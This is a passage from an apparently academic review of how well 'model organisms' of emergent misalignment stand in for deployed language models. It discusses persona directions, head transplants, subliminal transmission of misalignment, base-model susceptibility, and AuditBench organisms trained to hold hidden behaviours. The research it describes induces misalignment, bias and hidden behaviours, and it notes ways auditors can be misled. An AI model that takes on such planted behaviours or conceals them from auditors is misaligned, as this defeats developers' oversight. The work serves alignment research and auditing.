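Dubiński and colleagues cite Murray and colleagues, who found that leading models behaved in unintended ways because they had learned accidental links between the format and content of separate batches of training data. Murray and colleagues did not study emergent misalignment, so their work supports the idea that real training creates prompt triggers, but not that those triggers release broad misbehaviour. If a developer found no such effect after training on a known batch of harmful data, in a test large enough to detect the rate predicted from the organism, that would be evidence against the organism's induction validity for that system.

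## Mechanistic validity: whether the same internal process is at work

Two models can respond alike to the same training and prompts through different internal processes. A model organism has mechanistic validity if the process that produces its misalignment also produces misalignment in the target. Belzung and Lemoine accepted either a cognitive or a neurobiological account of that process, and language model researchers also describe it at more than one level.

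### What could count as a mechanism

For each token, a language model computes a list of numbers called activations, and each layer of the network adds to those numbers. In Qwen2.5-14B, an open model used in several studies of emergent misalignment, the list has 5,120 entries and passes through 48 layers. Unlike the weights, the activations depend on the prompt.

A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. To find a direction for misalignment, researchers usually record activations while the model processes misaligned and aligned answers to the same questions, then subtract one average from the other:

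*v* = average activations on misaligned answers − average activations on aligned answers.

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

A feature is a direction that researchers find without choosing the concept in advance. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations using only a few of a very large number of directions at a time. They then work out what each direction represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

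A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. These are often attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one.

Personas and goals describe a model at a more psychological level, as helplessness does a rat. A persona is a consistent character in a model's answers, and a goal is an outcome that the model's actions tend to bring about in many situations. Researchers often name a direction after a persona, but the name is an interpretation. Experiments on emergent misalignment have mostly identified directions, features and heads, and finding these doesn't by itself establish that the model has a goal.

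### From a readable signal to a cause

A direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones may be only a marker. It may also pick up differences in content or style, as Haseeb and Tahir point out in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). A signal can also appear without the behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. The feature could be a useful early warning, but high activity does not establish that a model is misaligned.

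To test whether a direction causes misalignment, researchers change the activations while the model runs. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer and *v* is a direction of length 1, the two basic operations are

adding: *h* → *h* + α*v*

removing: *h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

where α sets the dose and *h* · *v* measures how much of the direction is present. If adding the direction makes an ordinary model misaligned, it is enough to produce the behaviour in that model. If removing it makes a misaligned model behave well, the behaviour depended on it. In a transplant, researchers copy a component's activations from one model into the same place in another while both process the same text.

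These tests need controls because any large enough change to the activations will disrupt a model. Researchers therefore repeat the operation with random directions and check that the answers still make sense. The experiments that destroyed or activated cells in the rats' dorsal raphe nucleus followed the same logic.

Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers about the mechanism. Lemoine gives the example of antidepressants that act on serotonin. Their apparent success led many scientists to think that depression was mainly a serotonin deficit, but the drugs restore normal levels almost immediately, while patients improve only after three weeks. Similarly, pushing a model away from a direction might reduce misalignment that fine-tuning had produced through a different mechanism.

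### Persona features and a shared direction

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on its middle layer, then measured which features became more active in nine misaligned versions on 44 test questions. They added about a thousand of these features, one at a time, to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

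The strongest of these, which they named the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more probable. In their account, this also strengthens the character's other habits.

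However, the internal changes varied with the training data. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement, and insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern. Adding the toxic persona to GPT-4o led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. A single misalignment score therefore combines behaviours that depend on different features.

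Also in 2025, Soligo and colleagues found evidence of a shared mechanism in a smaller model. They fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. As Drake and Eberstadt explain in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Soligo and colleagues took a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Adding it to the original model caused misalignment, and removing it from the fine-tuned version it came from and two others made them more aligned. Directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. This is good evidence of a common mechanism, but only among models fine-tuned from the same original model.

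*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports much less agreement when the training data differ in form.

| Training data compared | Model | Cosine similarity of the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.46 |
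| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.04 |

The shared direction may therefore belong partly to ordinary conversation rather than to misalignment. When the researchers removed the Olmo medical-advice model's own direction, its misalignment fell from 4.5% to 1.3%, but when they instead removed the direction found in the insecure-code model, it rose to 15.3%. That rise is hard to explain, because removing an irrelevant direction should have done little. The two mechanisms may interact even though their directions differ. Removing random directions as well would help rule out general disruption as the cause.

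*An Emergent Mirage* gives another reason for caution. Some internal measurements changed during fine-tuning, but the changes did not reliably coincide with the model becoming misaligned or recovering.

### Looking for the mechanism before fine-tuning

If harmful fine-tuning strengthens a character that already exists, researchers should be able to find that character in a model without such training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description. Nadaf did this in four subjects, including code, and the resulting sets of activation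 directions overlapped far more than random sets would.

Nadaf fixed these persona directions before testing them on any misaligned model.

| Procedure | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added at a high dose | 45.4% |

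Nadaf's experiment is the clearest case of both adding and removing the same structure, but it has two weaknesses as evidence of a mechanism for broad misalignment. First, removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the intervention may have removed the model's ability to play any reckless adviser. Second, when Nadaf removed the directions only after training, misalignment fell by just 36%. Either the fine-tuned model had other ways of producing misaligned answers, or the later removal was a weaker intervention.

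Drake and Eberstadt transplanted a persona direction between two models that shared only their pretraining. The recipient gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it supports the idea that part of the mechanism comes from pretraining.

Whether fine-tuning uses this direction can depend on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same insecure code with LoRA and by updating all the weights. With LoRA, the model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and its activations moved towards the persona direction. With full fine-tuning, the rate was 0.3% and the activations moved away from it. On an independent measure, however, both versions moved away, the fully fine-tuned one further. So a model may learn the task in another way even if it contains the mechanism and the training data can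 engage it.

### Attention heads in three organisms

Similar directions could come from different computations, so Haseeb and Tahir asked whether three organisms used the same attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and calculated a misalignment direction for each. They then copied the output of each of the 368 heads in the earlier layers, one at a time, from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations towards the misalignment direction.

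Three heads appeared in the top five for all three organisms. If each top five were chosen at random from all 368 heads, the expected number common to all three would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. Heads in the layers just before the measured layer probably had an advantage, but even if the choice were limited to the 96 heads in the six layers that supplied every top-five head, the expected number would be only about 0.014.

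To test whether these heads affected behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each organism's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads in the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

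The answers remained at least as coherent as before. The selected heads clearly contributed to the misalignment in the financial and sports organisms. In the medical organism, more than half of the misalignment remained, so a large part of its mechanism must be outside those heads.

They also transplanted the three shared heads between organisms. For this test they measured how strongly each organism favoured a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one, and calculated

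share recovered = (score with donor's heads − score with original model's heads) ÷ (score with own heads − score with original model's heads).

The financial organism, for instance, scored 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's and −0.037 with the medical organism's. The medical heads restored 0.070 of the 0.120 gap between the first two scores, or about 58%. Averaged over prompts, the six transplants recovered between 59% and 119%, so the heads were partly interchangeable.

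Haseeb and Tahir used only nine prompts for the replacement and transplant tests, trained each organism once, and took all the fixed answers from the medical organism. A head's output also reflects changes in earlier layers, so the shared heads may carry misalignment that begins earlier in the model. The choice of organisms is a more important limit, because all three learned from advice in a similar conversational form. The comparison of directions suggests that insecure code is most likely to differ, so adding an insecure-code organism would make this a much harder test.

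The result also leaves unclear what "the same mechanism" would mean in a target model with a different architecture, which may have no attention head in the corresponding position. Researchers would have to match components by function, much as Belzung and Lemoine treat corticosterone in rodents as the counterpart of cortisol in humans.

### The same behaviour made in different ways

Researchers who look inside a model organism may find traces of how they made it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 organisms made from two open models of about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations.

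The researchers used seven training techniques. The most realistic one included the quirk in the developer's own preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. The other six added the quirk to a finished model through preference pairs, example conversations or synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The researchers made another 96 organisms by distillation, in which a fresh model (the student) learns from the answers of a model that already has the quirk (the teacher).

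A stronger quirk is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until different versions showed the quirk about equally often. Nearly all the trained versions showed it at a rate within six percentage points of the realistic version's. The researchers then tried four ways of reading the quirk from the activations. One used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

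Large differences remained after this matching. The activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained organisms but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones, and 5.6% when the student's teacher had learned by preference training. The realistic version was among the two hardest to read for every quirk and both base models, with both oracles and steering. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using oracles, it made the quirk substantially harder to read in two, substantially easier in two and about the same in four. Rankings of the techniques also varied by quirk and base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance variation between runs probably does not explain the results, although the researchers checked this for only one quirk.

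These experiments measured how readable a quirk was, not whether its mechanism was the same, and two organisms could share a mechanism while one of them carried an extra, easily read trace of its training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that such a trace could come from the unnatural style of the fine-tuning data, which a student does not inherit because it learns from its teacher's ordinary answers. Similarly, high corticosterone in a mouse that was given the hormone is a trace of the procedure.

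The quirks were harmless and the models were small, so the effect may differ in size for serious misalignment in larger models. The results are still a strong reason to look for a proposed mechanism in organisms made by several methods before attributing it to the target. A detector that works on only one kind of organism may be responding to how that organism was made.

### Linking a prompt trigger to an internal state

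Conditional misalignment shows that a cue matters, but not how it works inside the model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that, after inoculation, a prompt was more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour if it produced activations similar to those from the inoculation prompt. Two prompts with little shared wording can therefore have the same effect if they put the model in a similar internal state.

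*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports a related pattern, using a measurement made before any harmful training. The researchers recorded the base model's activations on 822 prompts and calculated how far each was from the average for the training data, using 1 minus the cosine similarity as the distance. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. The researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 before calculating the correlation, so distance predicts the answer to a single prompt less well than this figure suggests.

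Distance from the training data stopped predicting harmfulness under changes to a prompt that kept its meaning. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the harmfulness score greatly, with an average spread of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. Distance was almost uncorrelated with these changes, while a direction fitted to the harmfulness of answers to other prompts had correlations between 0.53 and 0.75 in three models. The link between prompt and behaviour evidently involves more than closeness to the training data.

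So far the link is a correlation. To test whether it is causal, researchers could give an inoculated model a neutral prompt and copy in the activations that the inoculation prompt produces. If the misbehaviour returned, that internal state would be enough to produce it. They could also give the model the inoculation prompt but replace the resulting activations with those from a neutral prompt. If the misbehaviour then disappeared, the inoculation prompt must have worked through that state.

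### Four combinations of trigger and mechanism

Two systems can share the relation between a trigger and its effect, the mechanism, both or neither. Belzung and Lemoine used lactate-induced panic as an example of a shared relation with no known mechanism, and bulbectomy as an example of a shared mechanism without the shared relation. Each combination may have a counterpart in language models, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

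| | Same mechanism | Different mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Same trigger-effect relation | Bad medical, financial and sports advice in Qwen2.5-3B: each causes broad misalignment, partly through the same three heads | Bad medical advice and insecure code: prompts nearer the training data draw more harmful answers in both cases, but in Olmo the misalignment directions are almost perpendicular |
| Different trigger-effect relation | Misalignment from a prompt and from fine-tuning: the effect of distance differs, but both involve some of the same persona directions | LoRA and full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code: only LoRA causes much broad misalignment, and the activations change differently |

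The three advice organisms gave misaligned answers at fairly similar rates, between 27% and 35% of questions outside their training subjects. But Haseeb and Tahir did not vary the amount of harmful data, so it is unknown whether the organisms' dose-response curves are also similar.

The comparison between medical advice and insecure code is the best reason to assess induction and mechanistic validity separately. A researcher who looked only at which prompts produced harmful answers would conclude that the two organisms were alike. However, different directions are weaker evidence of different mechanisms than a failed transplant would be, and the unexpected result of the removal test leaves some doubt.

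Fine-tuning and prompting probably produce misalignment through mechanisms that overlap but aren't identical. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* compared fine-tuned models with models that were only prompted to be evil. Distance from the training data strongly predicted harmful answers in the fine-tuned models (an average correlation of −0.75) but not in the prompted ones (−0.08), and the researchers concluded that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch on an evil persona. Yet Nadaf obtained the persona directions from prompts alone, and removing them from a fine-tuned model eliminated about a third of its misalignment. The two studies used different models, so running both tests on one model would settle more than either study does alone.

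All four comparisons involve models that researchers altered or prompted. They show that an organism can meet one of the two criteria without meeting the other. But because none includes misalignment that arose in a deployed system, they do not establish any organism's mechanistic validity.

### Arguing from mechanisms or from past success

Researchers can argue from a model to its target in two ways. Mechanistic extrapolation has this form:

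1. In the model, cause *C* produces effect *E* through mechanism *M*.
2. *M* is similar in the target.
3. Therefore *C* will probably produce *E* in the target.

Statistical extrapolation relies on past success instead:

1. The model has correctly predicted the effects of several treatments of one class on the target.
2. A new treatment belongs to the same class.
3. Therefore the model will probably predict its effect as well.

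Lemoine argued in 2015 that drug research in psychiatry works more like statistical extrapolation than mechanistic reasoning, even though scientists often justify it in mechanistic terms. Researchers start with drugs that help patients, find out what those drugs do to animals, and use these effects to choose new drugs to test. In one test, an experimenter hangs a mouse by its tail, and the mouse stops struggling. The mouse looks little like a depressed patient and its behavior fits no accepted explanation of depression, but the test predicts the action of antidepressants well.

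The weak point of mechanistic extrapolation is the claim that *M* is similar in the target. Researchers can establish this only if they know the target's mechanism, and if they knew that, they would have much less need of the model. Lemoine thought this was the real difficulty with animal models of depression, and that "we do not know what to model" was a bigger problem than the differences between rats and people.

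He discusses a partial answer by the philosopher Daniel Steel. Researchers need not know the whole mechanism if they can compare the stages at which a difference would change the result. They can ignore earlier stages unless another path bypasses the stage they compare, and later stages unless these feed back into it. For emergent misalignment, a developer might check only whether a target model contains the persona directions and whether adding them makes it misaligned. But this check could miss a bypass, since Qwen2.5-32B learned to write insecure code with little use of the persona direction when it was fully fine-tuned.

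The objection is weaker for language models than for patients, since developers can add and remove activations in their own deployed systems. Researchers can therefore use an organism to develop a hypothesis with little effort, then test it on the target. They can also work in the other direction. Belzung and Lemoine complained that too little research starts from patients and returns to the laboratory, which they considered crucial for finding out whether a mechanism discovered in animals matters in the human disorder. For language models, researchers would start with misbehaviour that a company has found in a deployed model, locate the components that produce it, and check whether the organism uses them too. The objection still applies in full to systems that do not exist yet.

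The known parts of the mechanism also come from different models. Lemoine called the corresponding problem in psychiatry chimerism. Scientists needed at least three rodent models to trace the supposed path from one variant of a serotonin gene to symptoms of depression, and no single animal showed the whole path. For emergent misalignment, the evidence on persona features comes from GPT-4o, the evidence on shared heads from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and the evidence on the effect of the fine-tuning method from a Qwen model with 32 billion. Nobody has shown that these parts fit together in one model.

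Statistical extrapolation does not require knowing the mechanism, but it needs a record of predictions that researchers have checked on the target, including those that failed. Success on many organisms cannot replace that record. If researchers made all the organisms by fine-tuning on example conversations, for instance, a detection method could succeed on every one by picking up traces of the fine-tuning, and still fail on a deployed model that developed the same behaviour during ordinary training.

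## Homological and face validity: the base model, its behaviour and its internal signs

Some of the base models in these experiments may be poor stand-ins for a deployed system, even if the experiments are careful. Homological validity concerns how well the base model fills that role, while face validity concerns the behaviour and internal signs of the finished organism.

### Species and strain in language models

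Language models have no species, so researchers must decide which differences between base models matter. Architecture is the closest counterpart to species because it determines which parts a model has. A model without attention heads can't reproduce a mechanism that depends on them, much as a worm, which has no hippocampus, can't reproduce hippocampal shrinkage. Size also matters, because a very small model lacks abilities that some kinds of misalignment require.

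The term "strain" best fits a particular released model, with the tendencies it acquired in pretraining and post-training. If a company trains one copy of a model to refuse harmful requests and leaves another copy without that training, the two are different strains. A model family such as Qwen or Gemma is a looser grouping. Its members have the same developer and usually a similar design, but they can differ in size, and a model with 4 billion parameters cannot be a copy of one with 12 billion.

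The comparison with animals is weakest on inheritance, because a copy of a language model keeps everything the original learned, while a rat pup does not inherit its mother's learning. Pretraining could therefore count either as an early cause or as part of the strain. It seems sensible to call it an early cause when researchers vary the pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did, and part of the strain when they start from a finished base model. Counting it as both would credit a model organism twice for the same similarity.

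### Likeness by descent and likeness by design

Biologists distinguish homology, a likeness inherited from a common ancestor, from analogy, a likeness that arose separately. The bones of a bat's wing and a human arm are homologous, while the wings of bats and butterflies are only analogous. According to *Encore*, a review of rodent models of depression, all animal models assume an evolutionary homology between the animal's traits and those of the human disorder.

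A model organism starts as an exact copy of its base model, so the two are more closely related than a pup and its mother. It shares that ancestor with any product a company builds from the same base model. Developers generally start a new pretraining run from fresh random weights, so Llama and Qwen have no common ancestor. They are alike because their developers used similar designs and methods and much of the same web text.

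*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to detect common descent between models. A "teacher" model given a trait, such as a preference for owls, wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student this way. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved set of weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. Transmission is strong evidence of common descent but not proof, because it may also occur between different base models that behave alike.

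Models can inherit internal features as well. Anthropic built a tool that compares the features of two models. With it, they found a feature that controls pro-government censorship and propaganda in both Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made from a Qwen model. The American models in the comparison lacked this feature. Inheritance is the simplest explanation, although DeepSeek's own training could have produced or strengthened the feature.

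Homology matters most for claims about particular internal parts. Drake and Eberstadt could move a persona direction between two models because both came from the same pretraining run. If the target model has a different ancestor, researchers have to argue by analogy, which isn't always weaker. If unrelated models all become broadly misaligned after the same training, the cause is probably something they share, such as web text, and a new company's model is likely to share it too.

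### How susceptible the base model is

Just as some strains of rat are more prone to depressive-like states than others, some base models may be more prone to misalignment. To find out, researchers need to give several base models the same harmful training. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, did this with eight open models and 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour and expressed each increase as a share of the room left for it to rise:

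shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

If a model's rate rises from 20% to 60%, for example, the shift is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

| Base model | Average shift | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) | Change in ability tests (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
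| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The differences are large, but some may not reflect susceptibility to misalignment. Ministral lost the most ability, so some of its wrong answers may come from lost knowledge. Qwen3.8-27B may appear resistant because of the fine-tuning method. It has a hybrid architecture, and the added weights changed attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Similarly, a rat that does not respond to a drug may be resistant, or the drug may not have reached its brain. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once.

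Strain validity depends on whether the base model is about as susceptible as the target, so a susceptible strain isn't automatically better. Susceptible rats suit depression research because the patients did become ill. But a company's next model may be quite resistant, as the two newest models in the table were, and an organism made from Ministral would then exaggerate the danger of a bad batch of training data.

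The evidence on model size is mixed. Across 13 models, Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger ones became more misaligned after training on insecure code (*r* = 0.67), and only models with more than about 200 billion parameters did so consistently. Models that were better aligned at the start also lost more of their alignment, even after allowing for size. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relation with size, but their largest model has 70 billion parameters. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests how models behave as agents, smaller versions of GPT-5.4 misbehaved more (18.5% for nano, 14.3% for mini and 12.5% for the full model). These results need not conflict, because *AM-Bench* tested models as their developer released them, while the other two studies measured how much harmful training changed a model. A small model can misbehave more before training on insecure code and still be changed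 less by it.

### What a very small model can stand in for

The organisms in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* include models with half a billion parameters, whereas earlier ones had 32 billion. The researchers also produced misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest change that low-rank adaptation allows. It replaces a table of weights *W* with

*W* + *ab*ᵀ,

where *a* and *b* are two lists of numbers. For a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, training then sets 2,000 numbers instead of a million. With so little to examine, the researchers could find the point in training at which the model rather suddenly learned the directions that misalignment needs.

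A small model organism is useful for showing that the effects of narrow training spread to other subjects, and for forming hypotheses about how, just as the worm is useful for studying basic serotonin processes. It is a poor stand-in for misalignment that takes skill, such as carrying out a long plan while hiding it from a monitor, because it could fail simply for lack of ability.

Small model organisms are also a doubtful guide to how often a given cause produces misalignment. Insecure code had no consistent effect on smaller models, so a small organism may behave like the misaligned GPT-4o only because its makers induced misalignment in a different way.

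### The same rate but different misbehaviour

Most studies of emergent misalignment report only the share of misaligned answers to a few open-ended questions. This single number cannot show the combination of symptoms that Willner looked for. Domingues and colleagues checked how much it leaves out by scoring deception, discrimination, toxic content, flattery and four other behaviours separately.

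The rate of misaligned answers on the eight standard questions tracked the overall amount of misbehaviour fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.84) but was a poor guide to which kinds of misbehaviour a model showed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on these questions, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce. Averaged over the eight base models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on the standard questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

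The profiles can also mislead, because they express a rise as a share of the largest possible increase. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70%, so even a modest rise looks large. From a starting rate of 60%, for instance, a shift of 0.425 means a rise to only 77%. Ethological validity still requires comparing profiles, because two models with the same rate may differ as much as a patient who sleeps too much and one who hardly sleeps.

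### Damage unrelated to the misalignment

Willner also required that an animal show only features that clinicians see in patients. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note of June 2026, reports that many public organisms fail this requirement. The researchers compared organisms with their base models on general knowledge, instruction-following, needless refusals and the coherence of their preferences. They also measured perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token, so it is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

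Preferences became less coherent in almost every organism, including emergent misalignment organisms of several sizes. Most organisms still did well on general knowledge, so a developer who tested only that would have missed most of the damage. They followed instructions considerably less well, and none matched its base model on every test.

The most striking failures came from AuditBench. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 organisms made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours for auditors to find, along with smaller versions made from Qwen 3 14B. To make some of them, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional AI system, PRISM-4 from Nexus Research, that had the behaviour. Arcadia Alignment found two faults in the Qwen versions:

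- Qwen 3 normally writes its reasoning in a marked block before it answers. One organism, which defers to users, did this correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the base model. It filled some blocks with junk and left out the markers in other cases.
- Of 18,584 completions from the organisms trained on documents, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection with the prompt, which suggests that about 6% of all completions brought up the fictional system for no reason. About half of the unconnected ones also described the organism's hidden behaviour as an established fact.

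One of AuditBench's authors replied that the team had trained these models without reasoning, using a new conversation format that had no reasoning markers, and had relied on the Llama versions for its main results. This probably explains the broken reasoning, so we can infer little from the 56% about other organisms. The explanation does not make the Qwen versions suitable for studying reasoning, though. Another reader had found that similar training could destroy a larger Qwen model's ability to reason, and that the damage varied from run to run.

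A second critic thought the loss of coherent preferences might be real but considered most of the other evidence weak. The critic argued that perplexity on web text is a poor measure for a model trained to hold conversations. The losses in general knowledge were small and occurred mainly in models trained to be poetic, flattering or funny, which would be expected to answer exam questions less plainly and follow precise instructions less well. This is a good objection to treating every difference from the base model as damage, since some differences are the trait the researchers wanted. It applies much less to an organism that talks about PRISM-4 when asked what inspired the author of a book.

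The leaked text matters most for auditing. Another team replied that it had found similar leaks in many public organisms outside AuditBench. Its method generates many completions and ranks them by how much more probable they are under the organism than under a reference model. Completions that revealed the hidden behaviour often ranked in the top ten or hundred. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, a tool that prompted organisms to continue raw text helped an automated auditor find the behaviour in up to 87% of attempts on document-trained organisms, but 58% overall. Leaked documents may account for part of that success, and a model that became deceptive in ordinary training would have no such documents to leak.

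Arcadia Alignment separates three qualities of an organism. Severity is how strongly and reliably the organism shows the target property where it should. Training realism is whether that property would arise and persist in a plausible development process. Realism of behaviour is whether the organism otherwise acts like a model that a company might deploy. Severity matters most for testing safety methods against what Ward calls worst-case organisms, and realism matters most for learning how misalignment arises.

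### Three objectives for building an organism

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, turned similar concerns into measurements. They want a model organism to show the target behaviour, keep its base model's general abilities and produce natural outputs. All eleven earlier works they reviewed measured the target behaviour, but none fully measured the quality of ordinary conversation.

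Their main organisms are versions of Llama-3.1-8B with a bias in medical questions. One tends to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, one recommends aggressive treatment for young patients, and one prefers low doses for Asian patients. For each, they calculated

*r* = average of **1**[*M*(*x*) ∈ *Y*(*x*)] over questions *x* with the trigger

*r*<sub>c</sub> = the same average over matched questions without the trigger,

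where *M*(*x*) is the organism's answer, *Y*(*x*) is the set of biased answers, and **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A high *r* alone is not enough, because a model that diagnosed arthritis in everyone would have one. The gender organism passed if *r* was at least 75% and *r*<sub>c</sub> at most 5%. The original Llama scored 4.4% and 2.4%.

In a test of whether an organism's reasoning looks natural, the organism and its base model solved the same school mathematics problems. Another language model saw a few labelled examples and then guessed which model had written each new solution. The organism's score was 2(1 − *d*), capped at 1, where *d* is the share of correct guesses. Chance-level guessing (*d* = 0.5) gives a perfect score, and 77% accuracy gives 0.46.

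The activation test measures the traces that training leaves in the organism's activations. The researchers averaged the difference between the organism's activations and the base model's at the start of 10,000 web passages, then translated that difference into words. The score is 1 minus the share of those words that relate to the planted behaviour. Some organisms that Szablewski and colleagues had trained on documents about cakes scored only about 0.75 to 0.78, because words such as "recipe" appeared even though the passages were ordinary web text.

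### Moving an organism back towards its base model

The training method affected these scores. Wang, Bau and Wallace compared fine-tuning on example answers with preference training, and then merged some of the preference-trained organisms with the base model by averaging their weights:

*W*<sub>merged</sub> = (1 − *q*)*W*<sub>base</sub> + *qW*<sub>organism</sub>.

If a weight is 2.0 in the base model and 2.5 in the organism, merging at *q* = 0.8 gives 2.4. In one organism with the age bias, the bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as before merging, and fell below the required level only when *q* was 0.6 or less. The table averages five scores (general knowledge, medical accuracy, conversation, reasoning and activations), where 1 means no difference from the base model.

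| Training method | Age bias | Race bias | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 0.921 | 0.952 | 0.937 |
| Preference training | 0.958 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| Preference training, then merging | 0.970 | 0.987 | 0.983 |

Preference training clearly did less damage than training on example answers, mostly because it preserved medical accuracy. Merging added little improvement, and for race and gender its margin of error overlaps with that of preference training alone. Some improvement was guaranteed, since every score measures closeness to the base model and merging moves the organism closer to it. Merging may make an organism's behaviour more realistic but the causes of that behaviour less realistic, since the target probably would not have been merged.

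Mixing ordinary conversations into the training is a common remedy for traces in the activations, but it made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The model organisms picked up the style of the added conversations. When these came from one particular source, 11.1% of the organisms' solutions used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model.

### Whether damage changes what interpretability tools find

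Damage to an organism matters more if it also makes interpretability tools work less well. Wang, Bau and Wallace first tested this on 80 small organisms that another team had trained to follow hidden rules about which cars to buy. They retrained each organism with preference training, then checked whether the tools became better at revealing its rule. The logit lens, which translates a model's internal activations into words, improved more on organisms that regained more general ability. Changes in the ability scores explained 25% of the variation in its improvement, beyond the effect of how many steps the rule had.

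A second analysis of the original organisms shows how such a link can mislead. More capable organisms were easier to audit with nearly every tool. They were also easier to audit for an auditor that saw only ten of each organism's answers and had no other contact with it, so the auditor's success could not have depended on the organism's conversational ability. The researchers traced the link to the rules. A simple rule is easier to guess, and training a model to follow it does less damage. The link disappeared once they allowed for this.

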